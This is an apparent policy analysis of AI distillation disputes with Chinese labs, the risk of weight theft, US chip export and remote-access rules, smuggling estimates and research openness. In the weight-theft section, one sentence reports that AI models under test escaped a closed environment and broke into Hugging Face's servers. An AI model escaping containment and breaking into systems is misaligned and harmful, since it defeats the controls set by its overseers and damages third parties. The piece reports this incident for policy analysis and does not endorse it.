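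Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 appeared. That is too short for Fable to have been the main source of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but developers use another model's answers mostly in the last stage of training. If MiniMax could redirect its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, Moonshot could perhaps have added some of Fable's answers late in training. It could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had already alleged.

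Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of business, denied that the company had built K3 by distilling other models and credited three of its own inventions. He said one of them, which Asia Times calls "Moon Clip", doubled training efficiency. It appears to be MuonClip, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training that Moonshot published in 2025, though Asia Times describes it as a filter that keeps out other companies' data, which would directly answer the charge. The other two inventions help the model handle long documents and reason faster, so a company could use all three and still train on Claude's answers.

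In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless. It pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one good example supports the distillation claim. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, said in July that it had used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model.

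The comparison leaves out how each company got its data. Anyone may download and run Kimi K2.5, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese companies got Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, distinguishes training on Claude's answers already on the web from using 25,000 false accounts to generate new ones. The distinction also matters when weighing evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but text from American models is all over the internet, so a Chinese model could have picked up such traces without anyone opening a false account.

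Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft. Some officials also wanted export controls on the Chinese open models. Nvidia and smaller technology companies campaigned against that proposal.

Very little of this happened. By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou reports that David Sacks thought the companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to step in. Congress concentrated on what the government buys. A House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and a section of the Senate's draft defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon, including for models distilled from Chinese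 ones. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described another bill, which would have a federal standards agency write guidance on defences.

Stout argues that the threatened measures did not address what the government says Moonshot did, which was to use false accounts and smuggled chips. Restrictions on open weights would affect neither. An Entity Listing would not stop an American from downloading K3, since published software is generally outside the EAR. Sanctions on the file would run into the exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout would leave policing to the companies that provide access, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator can.

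Anthropic's October results support Stout's view of who can act fastest. They also show a weakness in the proposal, because distillers are paying customers and a provider loses money by refusing them. Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services if its competitors did not follow. American developers have been slow to share information about attacks, partly because their lawyers worry about antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the government issue guidance saying that narrow cooperation of this kind is lawful, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

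### Stealing the weights

Distillers have to keep collecting answers because each new model needs new ones, while someone who steals the weights needs to succeed only once. The thief can run the model without an account, train the safeguards out of it and read its hidden reasoning. The thief can also see the full probabilities for every word, which makes distillation in the original sense possible.

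*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues from the research organization RAND, is the usual standard for judging defences against the theft of model weights. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
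| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues did not think a company could reach SL5 alone. It would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

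Outsiders can't easily judge how well laboratories meet these levels, since a company that published its weaknesses would be helping attackers. Anthropic made one of the clearer statements in May 2025, when it adopted the stricter security that includes a cap on outgoing data. It said these measures were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company in particular. On RAND's scale, that is well short of SL4 and does not quite cover SL3. Anthropic has had eighteen months to improve since then, and other companies may be better or worse.

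Two incidents in 2026 give some reason to doubt that AI companies can protect their models from theft. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Neither incident exposed a leading model's weights, but both companies had strong reasons to prevent these failures, which happened without a state-backed attack from outside.

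If the thief is China's intelligence service, a licence requirement protects closed weights only as well as the developer's security does. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to connect licensing to security by setting security conditions for weights stored abroad. It would have done less to protect weights kept on servers in the United States, which a foreign service might steal just as easily.

### Linwei Ding

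In the best documented theft of AI secrets, a Google employee took confidential documents but no model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its data centres. Over about a year, starting in May 2022, he copied thousands of pages to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

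While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded an AI company in China. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build a supercomputer like Google's. The FBI arrested him in California in March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees were not secret.

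Prosecutors did not need export law to pursue Ding. They could reach him because he lived in California and Google had records of what he copied. If he had moved to China before anyone noticed, the same charges would probably have achieved little beyond keeping him out of the United States. Engineers also carry some of the kind of know-how in those documents in memory, and a jury would have had much more trouble convicting an employee who had copied nothing but knew how the system worked.

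### Which laws reach a foreign actor

| Tool | Fits theft of weights? | Fits distillation? | Effect on a company in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Yes | Doubtful | Applies if part of the conduct was in the United States, but needs a defendant or assets within reach |
| Computer-crime law | Yes, if the thief broke in | Only in some cases | Same |
| Terms of service | Beside the point | Yes | The provider can close accounts |
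| Entity Listing | Yes, as a penalty | Yes, as a penalty | Cuts it off from controlled American items |
| Financial sanctions | Yes, as a penalty | Yes, as a penalty | Freezes American assets and blocks payments |
| Export licence | No | Hardly | Binds the American supplier |

American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights easily fit this definition, but a model's answers do not, because the developer sells them to the public and the law allows people to study a product to learn how it works. A developer could reply that using false accounts is misrepresentation, which is an improper way to get a secret, but it would still have to identify the secret that the answers revealed.

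The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to use a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model therefore probably does not break it. Somebody who returns under another name after a ban has a weaker defence.

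Maldonado (2026) writes in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that neither statute is likely to be enough against large, state-linked campaigns. The bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have officials identify the companies behind such campaigns within 180 days and publish their names. A Commerce committee would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

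Maldonado supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies on companies' terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. A company could in effect widen a federal sanctions law by changing its terms. Interconnects recalls that academics in the United States used to worry about the same clauses, although no developer took action against the academics. Maldonado's alternative definition, account fraud combined with systematic extraction, covers what the Chinese laboratories allegedly did but not the ordinary technique. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name, which Kratsios did not do in July.

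It is unclear how much a listing would achieve. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when, according to Anthropic, it distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. A listing restricts American suppliers from dealing with a company, but Anthropic did not know it was dealing with Zhipu. The threat of a listing may matter more to a laboratory that still depends on American technology. DeepSeek could also be listed on other grounds, since an American official has accused it of supporting China's military, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026).

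Financial sanctions would hurt more, because a laboratory that sells its services worldwide needs banks and foreign customers. Just Security approves of the bill permitting sanctions without requiring them, because the President could then offer to withhold them if a laboratory stopped. Sanctions would also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open models, and those companies would need time and clear rules to move away from them.

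Export licensing is the control least suited to preventing distillation, because someone who distils a model through a false account does not apply for a licence. A licence requirement keeps such a user out only if the provider checks every customer's identity or turns the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

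## Chips and rented computing as the point of control

A laboratory that trains a model on Claude's answers still has to run a large number of chips for weeks, and then more chips to serve its customers. The United States has therefore aimed most of its AI controls at chips and, since November 2026, also at foreign data centres that rent them to Chinese companies.

### Why hardware

The case for controlling hardware instead of models rests on several claims, and each has a standard objection.

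| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Chips are objects that officials can count and trace | Smugglers can move them through shell companies |
| They cost so much that only large, visible companies can buy enough | A company can rent them instead |
| Few firms can make good ones, and those firms depend on American technology | China is building its own industry |
| Training a leading model takes a great many of them | Better training methods need fewer |
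| So does running a model for millions of users | Small models run on ordinary hardware |

The original price of an H100 works out at about $25,000 in several smuggling cases collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At that price, the 20,000 H100s that could reach 10²⁶ operations in nearly five months would cost $500 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Because TSMC uses some American equipment, the chips fall under the foreign direct product rule.

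The controls can still work even if all the objections are partly true. Each smuggled chip adds only one chip, whereas a single leaked weights file can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. Most of the dispute is therefore about quantities, and BIS needed a unit to measure them.

### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bit length

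The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Chips are faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts the speeds on one scale. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. "Dense" means the chip does every calculation. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but BIS does not count this rate.

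| Chip | Trillion dense operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed for 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| H20 (made for China) | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 5,068 |

The last column uses the limit in the November 2026 rule.

Researchers often count chips in H100-equivalents, which work much like total processing performance (TPP). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. In Epoch AI's smuggling data, 400 A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents, which matches the ratio of the two chips' TPP.

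TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a lot for running a model. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so it is poor for training. But it is good for answering questions because it reads memory slightly faster than the H100, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35.

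### The rules from 2022 to January 2026

BIS set its first limit in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes this as a ban on anything as good as the A100, which only just met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections, and sold them legally in China. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

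A second rule, in October 2023, refined the scope of the first, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) put it. BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This kept companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips to be used as one. Chips below 4,800 now needed a licence, or at least advance notice to BIS, if they met either of two tests:

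- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed the H20 around these numbers. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the first threshold, and its density of about 2.9 is a little below the second. The 2023 rule also extended the controls to many more countries through which chips might pass, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

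The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. Most countries got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count against it. The favoured allies had no limit, and China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that some buyers in the allied countries had to promise not to transfer the chips elsewhere, even by renting out their use. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the promise in advance. The administration abandoned the quotas in May 2025.

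In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The rule on matching chips was an attempt to address the weakness in TPP. By then, according to Epoch AI, China had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

The government reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the sales had to resume to restart Chinese shipments of rare earth materials, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. McGuire thinks the ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better American chips.

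On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now it would review applications case by case. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, measured in TPP, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that President Trump also put a 25 percent tariff on them.

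McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026, an assumed figure, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the effect on legal sales uncertain.

### Renting, and the rule of November 2026

While these rules changed, a Chinese company could usually rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. It could sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data there and train a model on several thousand H100s. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this freedom to the 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. It concludes that the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not overturn it.

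Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case.

Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The rented chips total 7.9 million TPP, and nobody needs a licence under this rule. Now suppose the owner rents the same company 300 more at a second site. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. The owner needs a licence only if the two sites are linked in this way, which brings the total to 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting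 on the limit and on how sites are added up. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The limit is low for training but fairly generous for other work. At 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. They could train the smaller model discussed earlier, which has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, in about seven and a half months. A Chinese laboratory could still use that many chips to fine-tune existing models, run experiments or offer a modest service to foreign customers.

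BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which it says do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese video company may therefore rent computing power above the limit to choose clips for its users. But the same chips can also train a language model, and the data centre would have to know enough about its customer's work to tell the difference.

### A condition on the chip

The rule restricts renting without treating the rental as an export. When the Shenzhen company logs in from China, it needs no licence and, on BIS's long-standing view, receives no controlled item. The licence requirement applies to whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. Under the EAR, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use or end user. The Norwegian owner can therefore make a transfer by letting a large Chinese customer use its chips, even if nobody moves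 them. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the owner had no part in the original sale.

This gives BIS a firmer legal basis than it had for the June order on Anthropic's models, because the chips are clearly controlled items that have left the United States. BIS also removed the usual allowance for small shares of American content, so a foreign server that contains controlled American chips is covered however little of its value they make up.

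A chip in a Virginia data centre has never been exported, so the condition doesn't apply to it, and the Shenzhen company could apparently rent 2,000 H100s there without triggering the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case by regulating remote access. Chinese-made chips are also mostly outside the rule, wherever they are.

The method also works poorly for existing rentals. If the Norwegian data centre had served a large Chinese customer for years, the rental could continue without a new sale or change of use. BIS gave such data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." Those restrictions would affect the next order of chips, a real threat to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

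The part of the rule covering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is simpler because it applies by destination. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporter reports the shipments every month. So Microsoft can keep supplying a data centre in Malaysia with chips without individual licences, while a local competitor has to apply for them. The exemption may reduce smuggling, since a large American company has more to lose, but it also favours American cloud companies.

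These controls depend on data centres knowing who their customers are. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the restricted countries must now identify their end users. ChinaTalk had argued for such checks even if the government did not want to stop anyone, because without them it could not know how China was using American chips. A front company in Singapore can get past a careless check, as SAP's Iranian customers did in Turkey. However, using a thousand chips for several months is harder to hide than downloading software, because somebody has to pay a very large bill.

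The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay had little to do with whether chips can be traced.

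### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them.

One estimate of chip smuggling starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in diversions alleged in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess was that a quarter of diverted chips had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The adjusted total was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

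The other estimate starts with sales inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the probable sales of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brought the total to about 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
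|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Washington research organization CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

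The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of people at the server maker Supermicro, account for almost nine-tenths of the total in the list of alleged diversions. Prosecutors accuse the Supermicro group of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the number of Nvidia chips the company imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, about 86,000. Some of the other 50,000 may be outside China.

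Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

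In his more guarded written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. This describes what Nvidia believed, so it would be true even if the company had missed obvious signs. The Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Senator Elizabeth Warren partly blamed officials, asking why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

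Huang also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. Congress is considering a stronger version of this idea in the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized places. One way to do this is to have a trusted server send the chip a request and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply wouldn't prove that the chip had left Malaysia, since a bad connection could also cause one, but it would give an inspector a reason to visit.

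### What China makes for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei.

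Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. The United States restricted its export in December 2024, and Huawei has been using up its stockpile. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. McGuire says that TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent a repeat by giving chip factories fewer ways to conclude that an advanced design from a customer in a restricted country is not an AI chip.

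McGuire reached similar conclusions a year earlier, but he treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, so Chinese production has grown faster than most people expected. The comparison with Nvidia hardly changed, because Nvidia also grew and its chips improved.

Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but Epoch AI found that it had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's sales. This supports the common criticism that the controls give Chinese companies a protected market in which to improve. Huang made a version of this argument to the Senate, saying that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, an outcome Nvidia would profit from. But China had its own reasons for wanting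 domestic chips and has turned American ones away, so Huawei would probably have received government support even without the controls.

Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The smuggling estimate fits this reasonably well. Epoch AI puts the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled Nvidia chips at 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China has about 9 percent of the total.

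China would almost certainly have more AI chips without the export controls. Before the controls began, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue there. Some of that revenue came from other products, such as gaming chips, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many AI chips China would have bought.

### Whether the shortage slows Chinese models

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. DeepSeek is in a position to know, although a chip shortage is also a convenient explanation for trailing American models. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, and that the company still used Western hardware to generate most of its answers to users.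 A likely reason for such trouble is the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

It is much harder to say how many months the shortage has cost. The amount of computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a model's quality depended only on training computation, and each country's laboratories used chips in proportion to its total, then China's lag in years, t, would follow from

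4.2ᵗ = 72 ÷ 10

which gives about 1.4 years, or 16 months. The measured gap between Chinese open models and the best closed ones is only about three to seven months. The calculation is crude, but the difference is large enough to need explaining. Distillation probably accounts for some of it, and published research and good engineering for more. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which do not count towards China's 10 percent. The November rule will reduce that last source, so the gap could widen in 2027.

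Chatham House sees the record as evidence that chip controls will largely fail to slow China if the United States relies on them alone. It cites smuggling, but gives more weight to the fact that developers increasingly get better results from more efficient algorithms and designs. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek still released a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors.

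McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as the one clear American advantage, and a growing one. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025, and under the companies' own plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

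If the aim of the controls is to keep the United States ahead, efficient methods weaken them less than Chatham House suggests. A method that doubles what a laboratory gets from each chip helps a rival with ten times as many chips at least as much, provided the rival learns the method too. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them. Chatham House's objection is much stronger if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because each improvement lowers the number of chips that ability requires, and eventually a few hundred smuggled chips will be enough.

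Chatham House also argues that the race is partly about how quickly a country puts AI to use across its economy. Small models running on cheap hardware would help China do this. But serving a large model to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, so a shortage may do more harm in deployment than in training. The short lag in benchmark scores would not reveal that harm, because testing a model takes far fewer chips than serving it to a whole country.

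Its complaint about inconsistency is harder to answer. In 2025 and 2026 the US government abandoned a worldwide quota, banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, approved a chip six times as powerful, and then restricted rentals that it had permitted since 2009. Allied governments and companies plan data centres years in advance and could not have predicted most of this. Chatham House would add other layers of control, including checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, so that an adversary would have to get around several at once. The November rule adds a version of those cloud checks, but the H200 policy still lets Chinese companies apply to buy chips that they can now rent in quantity only if the foreign data centre has a licence.

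## Research openness and foreign researchers

Chip controls mostly burden companies that sell or rent hardware, but controls on knowledge also affect the researchers who produce it. Many of them are foreign nationals who work in the United States and expect to publish their findings. Since 1985, American policy has tried to keep ordinary science out of export control by exempting what the rules call "fundamental research."

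### Directive 189

In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a 1982 study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviets, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

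President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict. Under the directive, fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and the funding agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards the money.

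A professor should therefore know at the start whether a project is secret. But the directive covers only federally funded work, and it allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The loophole is most likely this exception for statutes, since export controls are based on them.

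Section 734.8 of the EAR contains its own exclusion. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results of fundamental research are outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Unlike the directive, the EAR's definition of fundamental research, quoted in SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons." The definition does not depend on who pays for the work or where it happens.

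### Four projects

Suppose a university group finds a cheaper way to train language models and writes a paper about it. The method is outside the EAR from the start, so a Chinese doctoral student can work on it without a licence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the research qualifies for this exclusion if the group intends to publish it, even if no journal ever accepts the paper. But the exclusion covers only the results of the research, so if a company lends the group controlled source code, showing it to the student may still be a deemed export.

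A company's paper can also qualify, but companies usually review papers before release and remove some material. If a paper describes a new model's design and test scores but omits the mixture of training data, only the published part falls outside the EAR. The mixture remains subject to the EAR because the company never intended to publish it.

Training methods that a laboratory keeps to itself fail the test, however basic the science, but sharing them doesn't necessarily require a licence. Cremean notes that the existing controls on AI software are narrow and aimed at niche products, so most unpublished methods are not on the control list, and a company can share them with most of its foreign employees. BIS could change this immediately with an is-informed letter, as it did in June 2026 when it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models.

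If a company funds university research under a contract that lets it veto publication, the results do not count as fundamental research while the veto lasts, even if the company never uses it. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, tells its staff that they also lose the fundamental research exclusion if they accept limits on which nationalities may join the team. A university that agrees to keep foreigners off a project, perhaps as a precaution, can therefore bring the work under export control.

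### Whether controls can separate the benefits from the leak

Hardly anyone disputes that open research speeds up science and lets outsiders check what companies claim about the safety of their models, or that it also gives rivals the results. The case for controlling research starts from these points, but it also requires that rules can keep results from rivals without losing most of the benefits of openness.

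The deemed export rule restricts who may see controlled work by nationality, rather than keeping whole subjects secret or limiting which details researchers publish. This is awkward in AI because so many of the researchers are foreign. The think tank MacroPolo traced a sample of authors whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and the rule exempts permanent residents as well as citizens. Still, an American laboratory that excluded Chinese nationals from its best work would lose some of the researchers who do that work.

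Most of the evidence on how restrictions affect collaboration comes from other fields. In 2024, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues published a study of the National Institutes of Health's investigations into foreign ties, which began in 2018. They compared American life scientists who had co-authors in China to those whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with co-authors in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when the comparison took citations into account. An investigation that can end a career is more frightening than a licence form, so the result probably overstates the effect of an ordinary export rule. But it does suggest that scientists avoid lawful collaborations when they fear getting into trouble.

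### The NeurIPS rule

NeurIPS caused a similar scare in 2026. On 23 March, the American foundation that runs it released a handbook that, according to Caixin Global (2026), explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The foundation said it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations. The rule seemed to shut out several Chinese technology companies.

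The exclusion for published work does not settle whether sanctions apply, because sanctions restrict dealings with people, regardless of what information they already have. A conference may be allowed to put a paper online but not to review it for a sanctioned author. By contrast, the Export Administration Regulations do not stop a company on the Entity List from submitting a paper for publication.

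NeurIPS (2026) apologized and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The handbook had linked to a government search tool that covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. The revised rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organizations under the strictest sanctions, and anyone the foundation reasonably believes is affiliated with them. (The new text places the office that keeps the list in the State Department. It is in the Treasury.)

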